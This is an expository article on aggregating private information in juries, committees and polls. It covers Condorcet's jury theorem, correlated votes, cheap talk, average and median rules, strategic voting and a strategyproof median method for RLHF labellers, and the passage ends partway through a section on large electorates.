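# Information aggregation from many privately informed senders in polls, committees and juries

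## Condorcet's jury theorem and the basic model

Information aggregation is the problem of turning evidence that many people hold separately into one decision. A jury has to decide whether a defendant is guilty, a committee whether a project will succeed, an electorate which of two policies will work better. In each case, the right decision depends on a fact that nobody knows for certain, but about which each member of the group has a little evidence. The oldest result on the problem is from the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in 1785 that a majority of only modestly reliable voters becomes almost certain to decide correctly as their number grows. Condorcet assumed that people vote according to their own evidence. Since the 1990s, economists and political scientists have asked what happens when people have reasons to vote differently, and whether a large group can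 still reach the right decision.

### States, signals and beliefs

The *state* is the unknown fact on which the right decision depends. In a criminal trial it has two values, guilty and innocent. A *signal* is one person's private, noisy evidence about the state, such as a juror's impression of a witness or a doctor's reading of a scan. In the simplest model, signals also take two values, and their *precision*, written $p$, is the probability that a signal matches the true state. If $p = 0.6$, a juror receives a "guilty" signal with probability 0.6 when the defendant is guilty, and an "innocent" signal with the same probability when the defendant is innocent. A signal with a precision of one half is worthless. A *sender* is anyone who reports or votes on such private information, such as a juror, a voter, a poll respondent or an adviser.

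A juror's *prior* is the probability she assigns to guilt before she receives her signal, and her *posterior* is the probability she assigns afterwards. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds of guilt are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of her signal if the defendant is guilty divided by its probability if he is innocent. The ratio is $p/(1-p)$ for a "guilty" signal and $(1-p)/p$ for an "innocent" signal.

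Suppose a juror starts with a prior of one quarter on guilt, or odds of 1 to 3, and her signal has precision 0.6. A "guilty" signal multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which brings them to 1 to 2 and her posterior to one third. An "innocent" signal would instead multiply them by two thirds, for a posterior of about 0.18. If she saw a second juror's "guilty" signal as well as her own, she would multiply by 1.5 again and reach odds of 3 to 4, a posterior of about 0.43, so she would still think innocence more likely.

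Multiplying ratios like this is valid only if the signals are *conditionally independent*, meaning that, given the state, one person's error is unrelated to another's. Signals of equal precision then cancel in pairs, one "guilty" against one "innocent", and only the margin between the two sides matters. Starting from even odds, a majority that leads by $d$ signals is right with probability $1/(1+((1-p)/p)^d)$. This probability does not depend on the size of the group, so a split of 8 to 6 is exactly as strong evidence as a vote of 2 to 0. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) reports the figures for 14 advisers of precision 0.7. Before anyone sees the votes, the majority has a 0.938 chance of being right. Once the split is known to be 8 to 6, the chance falls to 0.845.

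The same arithmetic gives a benchmark. A decision-maker who sees every signal, starts from even odds and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad does best by choosing the option that most signals support. A majority vote reaches the same decision if everyone votes according to their own signal.

### The theorem

Let an odd number $n$ of voters each be right with probability $p$, independently of one another. The probability that a majority is right is the chance of getting more than half of $n$ tosses of a weighted coin to land on the correct side:

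$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ voters are right, and the sum runs over every $k$ that makes a majority. Condorcet's theorem is that if $p$ exceeds one half, $P_n$ rises with $n$ and approaches 1. With three voters and $p = 0.6$, the probability that all three are right is 0.216 and the probability that exactly two are right is 0.432, so $P_3 = 0.648$.

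| Voters | $p = 0.4$ | $p = 0.6$ | $p = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.352 | 0.648 | 0.784 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 101 | 0.02 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |

By the law of large numbers, the share of voters who are right approaches $p$ as the group grows, so if $p$ is above one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be right. At $p = 0.6$, the share has a standard deviation of about 0.15 among 11 voters, so a wrong majority requires a deviation of less than one standard deviation. Among 101 voters the standard deviation is about 0.05, and a wrong majority requires a deviation of about two. The probability of error shrinks exponentially with $n$; Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, give the standard bound, $\exp(-2n(p-1/2)^2)$. Because the bound depends on the square of the distance between $p$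 and one half, voters who are only slightly better than chance need a much larger group to reach the same accuracy. At $p = 0.51$, it takes roughly 10,000 voters to match 101 voters at $p = 0.6$.

A separate argument is needed to show that the probability of a correct majority rises at every step. Two voters added to a group of odd size can change the result only if one side was ahead by a single vote and both new voters oppose that side. They correct a wrong majority more often than they overturn a correct one, by a factor of exactly $p/(1-p)$, which is 1.5 at $p = 0.6$. When the group grows from one voter to three, the probability of correcting a wrong result is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144, and the probability of overturning a correct one is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096. The difference, 0.048, is the increase in the probability of a correct majority from 0.600 to 0.648.

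When $p$ is below one half, the factor is below 1 and each step makes the majority less accurate. Each entry in the table's column for 0.4 is one minus the corresponding entry for 0.6. If 101 voters are each wrong 60 percent of the time, their majority is wrong 98 percent of the time, so a single voter would be a better choice. Larger groups amplify their members' tendency to be right or wrong, so the theorem supports enlarging a group only when $p$ is above one half. At exactly one half, group size makes no difference.

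### What the theorem needs

Condorcet's result rests on three assumptions. The voters' errors are independent, the voters are equally competent, and each vote reports the voter's signal.

Equal competence is the least troublesome assumption, at least for very large groups. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, proved a version without it, in which the group's average competence replaces $p$. The long-run result survives, but accuracy may no longer improve steadily as the group grows. If an expert who is right 90 percent of the time sits on a panel with two people who are right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.792, so the expert would do better deciding alone. Committee designers therefore have to consider whether adding weaker members helps, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's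 *Jury Theorems* (2021) reviews models in which some finite size is best.

The assumption about votes is easy to miss because Condorcet's formula uses $p$ for both the precision of a signal and the probability of a correct vote. These are equal only under *informative voting*, where each voter follows her own signal. In *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Peleg and Zamir (2008) explicitly assume that jurors do not use their information strategically. But even voters who care only about a correct verdict can have good reason not to vote informatively.

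Independence has attracted the most criticism. Even when a secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, the votes are usually not independent. Jurors hear the same witnesses, share a language and many assumptions, and sit in the same hot room, and any of these can lead many of them to the same mistake.

One can try to repair the assumption by requiring independence only conditional on all such common causes. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holding more of the circumstances fixed makes it more plausible that the remaining errors are independent and less plausible that voters are better than a coin flip in every set of circumstances. For example, jurors may do worse than a coin flip in a trial where a convincing witness lies.

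An invented example shows how much this can lower a jury's accuracy. Jurors are right 60 percent of the time over all trials, as before, but each is right with probability 0.7 in the three trials out of four where the evidence is sound, and with probability 0.3 in the fourth, where it is misleading. Given the quality of the evidence, the jurors err independently. A jury of 101 will almost always reach the right verdict when the evidence is sound and the wrong one when it is misleading. Its overall accuracy is therefore 0.75, where Condorcet's formula for $p = 0.6$ gives 0.98, and adding a thousand jurors would not improve it. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann have developed a jury theorem based on this idea, in which larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off at the probability that the shared evidence points the right way (plus half the probability that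 it is neutral). This seems a much more believable account of large electorates than near-infallibility.

### Counting correlated votes

Statisticians have a convenient measure of the loss. Take $n$ votes whose errors have the same variance and an average pairwise correlation of $r$. Averaging independent errors divides their variance by $n$. With correlation, the variance of the average is larger than that by a factor of $1 + (n-1)r$. The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent votes that would give an average with the same variance:

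$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/r$ and never exceeds it. The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling in the 1960s. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, similarly showed that a set of numerical estimates from dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller set from independent ones.

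In the trial example, the correlation comes entirely from the quality of the evidence. It equals the variance of the jurors' accuracy across trials, 0.03, divided by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so $r = 0.125$. Even this low correlation makes 11 jurors equivalent to only 4.9 independent ones and 101 jurors equivalent to 7.5, and no jury of any size is equivalent to more than 8. Stronger correlations have a large effect even in small groups. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine AI models judging the same texts, which leaves 2.18 effective votes.

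The effective number depends only on variance, but the accuracy of a majority depends on more than that. In *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989) studied one of the earliest models of dependent votes, in which each member copies an opinion leader with some probability. Suppose everyone's own judgment is right with probability 0.6, and members copy the leader one time in ten. When the leader is wrong, a follower is still right with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Because this is above one half, a large enough majority outvotes the leader when the leader is wrong, and its accuracy still approaches 1. Yet the effective number never passes 100, because followers' votes have a correlation of 0.01, and 100 independent votes would be right only about 98 percent of the time. If members copy the leader more than one time in six, followers are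 more often wrong than right when the leader is wrong, and even a very large group is no more accurate than the leader alone.

In 1992, Krishna Ladha dropped the leader and described dependence by the correlations between pairs of voters, which allows people to influence one another in any direction. Later models also cover dependence among larger groups. Together they suggest that correlation does harm in proportion to how often it can lead a majority into error, and a small average correlation does not rule that out.

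### Strategy, pivotal votes and cheap talk

To analyse whether people will report their signals truthfully, we need a model of what they choose and why. A strategy specifies what a person reports or how she votes for each signal she might receive. A *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each person, such that nobody expects to do better by changing only her own, given what she infers from her signal by Bayes' rule. Informative voting may not be an equilibrium, in which case Condorcet's formula describes behaviour that at least one voter would want to change.

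A vote is *pivotal* if it changes the outcome, given what the others do. A voter can gain or lose from her choice only when her vote is pivotal, because otherwise the outcome is the same whichever way she votes. Under majority rule with an odd number of voters, a vote is pivotal when the others split evenly. If everyone votes informatively and $p = 0.6$, the probability of this is 0.48 in a group of three, about 0.20 in a group of eleven, and about 0.01 in a group of 101.

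Advisers and poll respondents send messages instead of casting votes. Economists call these messages *cheap talk* if they are free to send, cannot be checked and bind no one. Cheap talk can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a firm that wants to put able people in a demanding job and less able people in an easier one. If a new employee also prefers the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie about her ability and the firm can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will always claim to be able, and the firm learns nothing because of her *bias*, the gap between the decision she wants and the one the decision-maker wants given the same facts.

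Most advisers fall somewhere between those extremes, and Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much one of them can convey. The state is now a number that the sender knows exactly, and the receiver chooses an action to match it. Suppose the sender always prefers a somewhat higher action than the receiver does. If the receiver took precise reports at face value, the sender would add her bias to the truth; if the receiver subtracted it, she would add it twice. Precise reports therefore can't be credible, but vague ones can, because the smallest available exaggeration is then too large to benefit the sender. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, consider a case in which the state is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, both sides lose the square of the distance from their preferred action, and the bias is one tenth. The most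 the sender can credibly convey is whether the state lies below or above 0.3. The receiver answers "below" with an action of 0.15 and "above" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two intervals. A sender who sees 0.25 would like an action of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she truthfully reports "below". At 0.3 she would like 0.4, which is exactly halfway between the two actions, and this is why the boundary lies there. Smaller biases allow more and finer intervals, but any bias rules out full precision, and with a bias of one quarter or more the sender can convey nothing.

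## Averages, medians and exaggerated reports

Condorcet's voters choose between two options, but some groups must choose a number, such as a budget or an interest rate. The two obvious ways to combine their members' reports are the average and the median, which is the middle report in order of size.

The best-known case is a contest at a livestock show in Plymouth, England, where visitors paid sixpence each to guess how much an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed, and the closest guesses won prizes. Galton borrowed the cards and reported in *Vox Populi* (1907) that the median of 787 legible guesses was 1,207 lb, against a true weight of 1,198 lb, an error of 0.8 percent. Individual guesses varied much more, with half of them either more than 3.7 percent below the median or more than 2.4 percent above it. Wallis later went through Galton's worksheets and reported small copying errors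 in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (2014). The median was really 1,208 lb, and the ox weighed 1,197 lb, exactly the mean of the guesses.

The average did better than the median on this occasion, but Galton preferred the median for group decisions. His biographer Karl Pearson, in the chapter *Statistical Investigations* (1924), quotes his objection that an average gives "a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". Visitors to the show could win a prize for accuracy and had no reason to care whether the crowd's estimate was high or low. But Galton was also thinking of juries setting damages and committees setting grants, whose members do care about the result.

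### Exaggerating into an average

Suppose five committee members must agree on what percentage of a fund to spend this year. Their *ideal points*, the percentages they would each choose alone, are 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90. Each member likes a result less the further it is from her ideal in either direction, which economists call *single-peaked preferences*. If all five report their ideals honestly, the average is 42 and the median is 30.

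Under averaging, the member at 60 can raise the result from 42 to 50 by reporting 100, and the member at 30 can lower it from 42 to 36 by reporting 0. If all five members exaggerate as much as possible, three report 0, two report 100, and the result is 40.

No member can then do better by changing only her own report. The members at 10, 20 and 30 want a result below 40, but they already report 0, and any other report would raise it. The members at 60 and 90 want a higher result and already report 100. No other result can be an equilibrium. If the result were above 40, at least three members would want it lower and would report 0, so the average would be at most 40. If it were below 40, the members at 60 and 90 would both report 100, so the average would be at least 40.

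In *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, Renault and Trannoy (2003) proved that averaging has a single equilibrium result in general, even if some reports carry more weight than others. Their model assumes that members know one another's ideals. Members who want a higher result report the maximum and those who want a lower one report the minimum, so only a member whose ideal equals the result may report something in between. In a large group with equal votes, the result is close to the number that equals the percentage of members who want more than that number. This holds exactly in the example, where 40 percent of the members want more than 40.

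The reports now show only which side of 40 each member is on. If the highest ideal were 61 instead of 90, the average of honest reports would fall to 36.2, but the equilibrium result would still be 40. Poll respondents have a similar reason to exaggerate if a policymaker responds to the average answer.

Renault and Trannoy still see a use for averaging. If 60 percent of taxpayers want all school funding to go to one kind of school and 40 percent want it all to go to another, the schools the minority prefers get nothing under the median but 40 percent of the funding under the average. The Canadian province of Ontario has used a similar system, letting households choose whether their property taxes go to public or separate school boards.

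### Why the median is safe, and Moulin's theorem

The median is *strategyproof*, meaning that no member of the committee can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. When the other four reports are put in order, a member's own report is the median if it lies between the second and third. If it is lower, the median is the second, and if it is higher, the median is the third. She can therefore obtain any result between the second and third reports and nothing outside that range. An honest report already gives her the point in that range closest to her ideal.

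Under a strategyproof rule, no member can gain by lying, but honest reporting may not be the only equilibrium. If all five members report 70, no single member can move the median, so this is also an equilibrium, even though four of them would prefer a lower result. *On the implementation of the median* proposes a variant that avoids this problem by counting each reported value only once when taking the median.

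In 1980, the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which other rules are strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked. *The Dimensions of Consensus* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2018) summarises his theorem, which covers rules that use only the members' reported ideals, treat all members alike, and never choose a result when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Such a rule is strategyproof exactly when it takes the median of the $n$ reports together with $n-1$ fixed votes, called *phantoms*, which the rule's designer sets in advance. Without the last requirement, there are $n+1$ phantoms.

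With five members, two phantoms at 0 and two at 100 cancel out and leave the ordinary median, while four phantoms at 0 give the lowest report. Four phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80 give 40 in the example, because the nine votes in order are 10, 20, 20, 30, 40, 60, 60, 80 and 90. Exaggeration under averaging also led to 40. Renault and Trannoy proved that when reports have equal weight and can go up to the top of the scale, the equilibrium under averaging is always the median of the ideals and equally spaced phantoms. The exaggerating committee therefore reaches the same result as honest members would under a strategyproof rule, but its reports contain much less information about what members want.

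Moulin's theorem needs single-peaked preferences. Suppose the committee is choosing how much to spend on a bridge, and the member with an ideal of 90 thinks half a bridge is worse than none. If the others report 10, 20, 30 and 60, her honest report makes the median 30, but by reporting 0 she can lower it to 20, which she prefers. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when people may rank the options in any order and three or more options can win, the only strategyproof voting rule is to let one fixed person decide.

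### Dropping the extreme reports

A common compromise is to discard the most extreme reports and average the rest. The Olympic mean, used in figure skating, leaves out the highest and lowest scores. The LIBOR interest-rate benchmark was an average of the middle half of banks' submissions. Many people believe that such trimming discourages exaggeration.

In *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) showed that members mostly still have an incentive to exaggerate when the highest and lowest reports are dropped before averaging. In the example, the reports are 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100. Dropping one 0 and one 100 gives an average of 33.3, and the three members who want less than this still report 0 while the other two still report 100. Dropping one more report from each end leaves only the median report, and the result is then the median ideal, 30. They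 also proved that more trimming never moves the equilibrium result closer to the middle of the scale or further from the median ideal, which may surprise a committee that adopts trimming in the hope of more moderate decisions.

The prediction relies on a demanding kind of equilibrium, in which no group of members can all gain by changing their reports together. Under the usual definition, almost any result is possible with trimming, because if everyone reports the same number, the rule discards any single different report as extreme.

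To see what people do in practice, they ran an experiment with 135 students at the University of Cyprus. In each round, groups of five chose a number from 1 to 100, and each student lost a point for every step between the group's number and her assigned ideal. A third of the students used the average, a third the Olympic mean and a third the median, for about 80 rounds each.

| Rule | Distance from equilibrium | Distance from honest result | Distance from median ideal |
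|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.6 | 8.5 | 17.0 |
| Olympic mean | 6.3 | 9.4 | 13.3 |
| Median | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Under the average and the Olympic mean, most reports were at the ends of the scale, and results were closer to the equilibrium prediction than to the prediction for honest reporting. Trimming made students with extreme ideals report somewhat more honestly, but not enough to offset its effect on the result. Under the median, most students reported numbers much closer to their ideals. The students could see one another's ideals and watch the reports change during each round, which probably helped them find the equilibrium, but members of a real committee would often know less.

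### When ideals depend on what others know

So far, each member has known what she wants and has only had to report it honestly. In Condorcet's problem, members want the decision to fit the state, so a colleague's evidence may change a member's mind. A central banker who sees weak demand in her region might want a higher interest rate if she knew demand was booming elsewhere.

*Voting with interdependent values* (Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues, 2023) models a member's ideal outcome as a weighted average of her own signal and the mean of the others' signals. It cites an estimate that the chairman of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee gave his own signal a weight of only 0.15 to 0.20.

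The proof that the median is strategyproof no longer works, because it assumes that a member's ideal outcome doesn't depend on what the others report. As with a vote, she need only consider the cases in which her report is pivotal, and she can infer something about the others' signals from those cases.

Five members have independent signals, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The result is the median of their reports. Each member's ideal result is half her own signal plus half the average of the other four, and her loss is the square of the distance between the result and this ideal. Suppose one member has a signal of 90. If everyone reports honestly, her report is the median only when two of the others have signals above 90 and two have signals below. In that case, the two higher signals are 95 on average and the two lower ones are 45, so the average of all four is 70 and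 her ideal is 80. A report of 90 is therefore too high in the only cases where it affects the result. In one equilibrium, everyone allows for this, and members with signals of 90 and 10 report 80 and 20.

Under averaging, the same members exaggerate. An honest average gives each signal a weight of one fifth, but each member wants her own signal to have a weight of one half, so she multiplies its distance from 50 by two and a half. A signal of 60 becomes a report of 75, and everyone with a signal above 70 reports 100.

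If the signals were public, the committee could minimise its members' total loss by choosing their average. We can therefore judge each rule by the mean squared distance between its equilibrium result and the average signal:

| Rule | Mean squared distance |
|---|---|
| Average, reports from 0 to 100 | 60 |
| Median | 46 |
| Average, reports from 19 to 81 | 23 |

Averaging does worse than the median when members can use the whole scale, but much better when reports are limited to a narrower range. With the limits at about 19 and 81, everyone with a signal above 62.5 reports 81. Signals between 62.5 and 100 average about 81, so that report is right on average for the people who make it. The median cannot do as well, because it depends only on the middle signal, and even the best use of that signal alone would leave a mean squared distance of 38.

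Rosar (2015), in *Continuous decisions by a committee*, proved that averaging beats the median if the designer chooses the admissible reports optimally and wants to maximise the members' total welfare. The result holds for any number of members and any degree of interdependence when signals are uniformly distributed, as in the example, and for large groups under a broader class of distributions. The best limits on reports are hard to choose in practice. In the example, they depend on the distribution of signals and on how much weight members give to one another's information. A designer who chooses the wrong limits may do better with the median.

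The degree of interdependence matters more if the designer does not adjust the limits. *Collective decisions with interdependent valuations* (Grüner and Kiel, 2004) earlier compared the two rules for different degrees of interdependence and applied the comparison to voting rights in the council of the European Central Bank, among other cases. In the example, if members give every signal equal weight, all five have the same ideal, and honest reporting under averaging is an equilibrium that gives the best result every time. If members care only about their own signals, they report honestly under the median, and the median does slightly better than averaging over the whole scale, with a mean squared distance of 95 against 107.

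Neither rule provides the guarantee that the median did when ideals were fixed. Gershkov and colleagues cite a proof by Feng and coauthors that, when signals can vary continuously and there are no payments, no rule that responds to reports can make honesty best whatever the others' signals turn out to be. With only two possible signals, a member can lie about which one she received but cannot exaggerate it. For that case, Gershkov and colleagues found rules under which honesty is always an equilibrium.

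### Finding the truth, and deciding several things at once

Even honest estimates can be wrong, so a group also needs a rule that combines them into an accurate result. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) extends Condorcet's theorem from majorities to medians. If people err independently, and each is more likely than not to avoid overestimating the true value and more likely than not to avoid underestimating it, the median becomes almost certain to equal the true value as the group grows. Both conditions can hold only if people sometimes hit the value exactly, though this may be rare. If shared evidence sometimes misleads most of the group, the median's accuracy levels off below certainty, as a majority's does.

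Dietrich and List also favour the median because nobody can manipulate it, assuming that each person wants to move the group's estimate towards her own. But an expert who wants the group to be right, and thinks that her colleagues know things she doesn't, is in the same position as the member with a signal of 90. The median is accurate when experts report honestly, but it does not guarantee that experts who want the group to be right will do so.

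Medians can also be inconsistent with one another when a panel estimates several linked quantities. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts put output per worker at 116, 87 and 106 thousand euros and the number of workers at 25, 39 and 26 million. Multiplying the two gives GDP estimates of 2,900, 3,393 and 2,756 billion euros. The medians are 106 thousand euros, 26 million workers and a GDP of 2,900 billion, but 106 thousand times 26 million is only 2,756 billion. Dietrich and List proved that when three or more quantities are linked in this way, no rule can always avoid both inconsistency and manipulation if it accepts every consistent set of estimates, treats the experts alike and is neutral between any two sets of estimates that divide the group.

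The panel could take medians for output per worker and the number of workers, and multiply them to get GDP. The results would be consistent, but an expert who cares about GDP could still manipulate them. The first expert thinks GDP will be 2,900 billion, but this method gives 2,756 billion. If she reports about 27.4 million workers instead of 25 million, her report becomes the median and GDP comes out at about 2,900 billion.

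Decisions with several dimensions are easier if any combination of values is possible. Suppose a group is choosing a site on a map, and each member wants it as close as possible to her own ideal point. Choosing the median east–west coordinate and the median north–south coordinate of the reported ideal points is strategyproof. Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, proved that for three or more people, in any number of dimensions, no other strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike has a better worst case. The total distance from the chosen point to people's ideal points is never more than $\sqrt{6\sqrt{3}-8}$ (about 1.55) times the smallest possible total. Rules that favour some members, such as counting one person's report twice in a group of four, can do better in small groups, but Jia showed that this advantage disappears as the group grows.

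The result also depends on which quantities the group votes on. Since 1974, the US Congress has voted on total spending before dividing it among programmes. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi found that voting first on a total and then on the differences between items often gives members better results on average than voting on each item separately, and is just as safe from manipulation.

### A median rule for training AI models

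Developers often train AI models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people called labellers compare pairs of outputs and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what the labellers prefer. Labellers may misreport their preferences to push the model towards their own views. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies how much damage this misreporting can do and whether a median can prevent it.

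In their model, each labeller's preferences are weights on $d$ known features of an output. They analysed an existing method that chooses the behaviour with the highest estimated total value to all labellers. A labeller who disagrees with everyone else can get her way by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. In the worst case, one such labeller can make the chosen behaviour almost worthless to the group.

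Full strategyproofness also limits the value a training method can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues used the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, with $k$ labellers, any strategyproof training method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average value in the worst case. Such a method must either follow one labeller's preferences whatever the others want, or always choose between the same two options.

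They avoid this limit by assuming that training can adjust each feature of the model's average behaviour independently of the others, and by accepting a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates each labeller's weights from her comparisons, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight on each feature. It then selects the behaviour that does best under the least favourable weights within those margins. The most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeller.

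The main cost is in data. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bound on the loss from using this method is

$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$$

The first term arises because the median of the labellers' weights differs from their average, and it shrinks as the number of labellers grows. The second comes from errors in estimating the weights, and it grows with the number of labellers. If that number doubles, each labeller must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant. The extra factor of $k$ remains in the bound even if all labellers want the same thing. The comparisons must also cover the whole range of behaviour that training could produce, because a lie could push the trained model towards any part of it. The analysis assumes that each labeller has fixed preferences, so the guarantee does not cover labellers who are pooling evidence about which answers are true.

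## Why rational voters may vote against their own evidence

In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) showed that informative voting, in which people follow their own signals, can be irrational even when everyone wants the right decision.

An *informative* vote follows the voter's own evidence, while a *sincere* vote is for whatever she would choose if she were deciding alone, given that evidence and her prior beliefs. Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, imagine a university department whose members give a job candidate a 10 percent chance of being good enough. A promising interview raises one member's estimate to 30 percent. Her informative vote would be to hire, but her sincere vote would be to reject, because the candidate is still probably not good enough. Even when a voter's informative and sincere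 votes are the same, she may have good reason to vote the other way.

### Three voters with a common goal

Three voters choose between A and B by majority. States A and B are equally likely, and everyone wants the decision to match the state. Each voter sees an A signal with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.4 in state B. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) uses these probabilities in an example about pandemic restrictions, where the state is whether the virus is dangerous.

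A voter deciding alone would follow her signal, because an A signal makes the odds 0.9 to 0.4, or 2.25 to 1, in favour of A, and a B signal makes them 6 to 1 in favour of B.

Now suppose the other two voters vote informatively. Her vote is pivotal only if they split, which happens with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 in state A and 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 in state B. A split has a likelihood ratio of 0.18/0.48 = 0.375, which favours B. If she saw an A signal, she multiplies this by 2.25 and gets odds of 0.84 to 1 for A. B is still more likely, so she should vote for B whatever her signal.

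In 1,000 such votes, 500 in each state, she sees an A signal in 650, and A is the right choice in 450 of those. The other two split in only 81 of those 450, compared with 96 of the 200 where B is right. By voting for B after an A signal, she corrects 96 decisions and spoils 81. She still believes that A is probably right, but when it is, the other two usually choose A without her help.

The voting rule doesn't match the strength of the evidence. One B signal outweighs two A signals, because their combined likelihood ratio, 2.25 × 2.25 / 6, is 0.84, and a ratio below 1 favors B. Yet if everyone votes informatively, following their own signal, the majority chooses A whenever two of the three signals are A. Informative voting would be an equilibrium if A needed all three votes. It is also an equilibrium under majority rule if the states are equally likely and both signals are equally strong,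 because a split between the other two voters then gives no information about the state.

A tie among the other voters is stronger evidence in larger groups. With 11 informative voters, a five–five split among the other ten has a likelihood ratio of 0.375 to the fifth power, or 0.007. If her vote decides the outcome, a voter who has seen an A signal should be 98 percent sure that B is right.

In *Sincere voting in large elections*, Acharya and Meirowitz (2017) reversed the result by adding voters who receive no information. In the example, if three voters in ten are uninformed and vote for B 85 percent of the time, A's expected share is 67.5 percent in state A and 32.5 percent in state B. These shares are equally far from one half, so a tie is equally likely in both states and the informed voters can safely follow their signals. The uninformed voters also have no reason to vote differently,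 because both options look equally good to them.

### McLennan's reply

Austen-Smith and Banks concluded that nobody had yet satisfactorily explained why majorities of rational voters should do better than individuals. McLennan (1998) provided such an explanation with a short argument in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*.

When voters share a goal, they all get the same expected payoff from any given combination of strategies. The combination with the highest payoff must be an equilibrium, because if one voter could do better by changing only her own strategy, the whole group would do better too, and the combination would not be the best. Informative voting is one of the available combinations, so this equilibrium is at least as good for the group. If informative voters become almost certain to decide correctly as their number grows, so do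 voters in some equilibrium.

In the example with three voters, the chances of a correct decision are as follows:

| Voting behaviour | State A | State B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vote informatively | 0.972 | 0.648 | 0.810 |
| All sometimes vote B after an A signal | 0.960 | 0.661 | 0.811 |
| Two vote informatively, one always votes B | 0.810 | 0.840 | 0.825 |
| Best decision if all signals were public | 0.729 | 0.936 | 0.833 |

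Under majority rule, the group does best when one voter always chooses B and the other two vote according to their signals. Each of those two is then pivotal only when the other has seen an A signal, which makes her own signal worth following. The voters would have to agree in advance on who ignores her evidence.

McLennan's argument also works if everyone must use the same strategy, because a change that would help the group if one voter made it would also help if every voter made it with a small probability. In the example, everyone votes for B after a B signal and for A after 97.7 percent of A signals. This is only slightly better than informative voting, but the improvement can be very large in bigger groups. In *The Art of Two-Round Voting*, Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues consider signals that point to A with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.6 in state B. If 101 people vote informatively,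 they almost always choose A and are right only 51 percent of the time. In equilibrium, they vote for A after about two thirds of A signals and never after a B signal. A's expected share is then about 60 percent in state A and 40 percent in state B, and the majority is right about 98 percent of the time.

Real voters probably would not find such an equilibrium. *The Art of Two-Round Voting* proves that a large class of elections has no equilibrium in which voters with the same preferences all follow the same rule without randomising. The survey *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (1999) describes strong laboratory evidence that people do vote strategically, though with errors.

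McLennan proved only that a good equilibrium exists. If everyone votes for A whatever their signals, no single voter can change the result, so this is also an equilibrium. Han and colleagues exclude such equilibria by requiring that no group of voters can gain by changing their votes together. They proved that, in large electorates, every equilibrium that meets this requirement almost always produces the decision a majority would want if it knew the state. Their theorem holds even if some voters want A or B regardless of the state, provided neither camp can decide the vote alone. It also requires that information about the state never make A more attractive to some voters and less attractive to others.

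### Large electorates with different preferences

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1997), in *Voting Behavior and Information Aggregation in Elections With Private Information*, studied elections in which voters need different amounts of evidence to support a candidate. They found that large elections have *full information equivalence*, meaning that the outcome is the same as if every signal were public, even though the share of voters who use their signals shrinks to zero as the electorate grows.

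Suppose a reform has an unknown benefit between 0 and 100. Each voter knows what the reform would cost her and wants it if the benefit exceeds that cost. Costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so if the benefit were known to be 80, 80 percent of voters would support the reform. Under majority rule, it should pass if the benefit is above 50.

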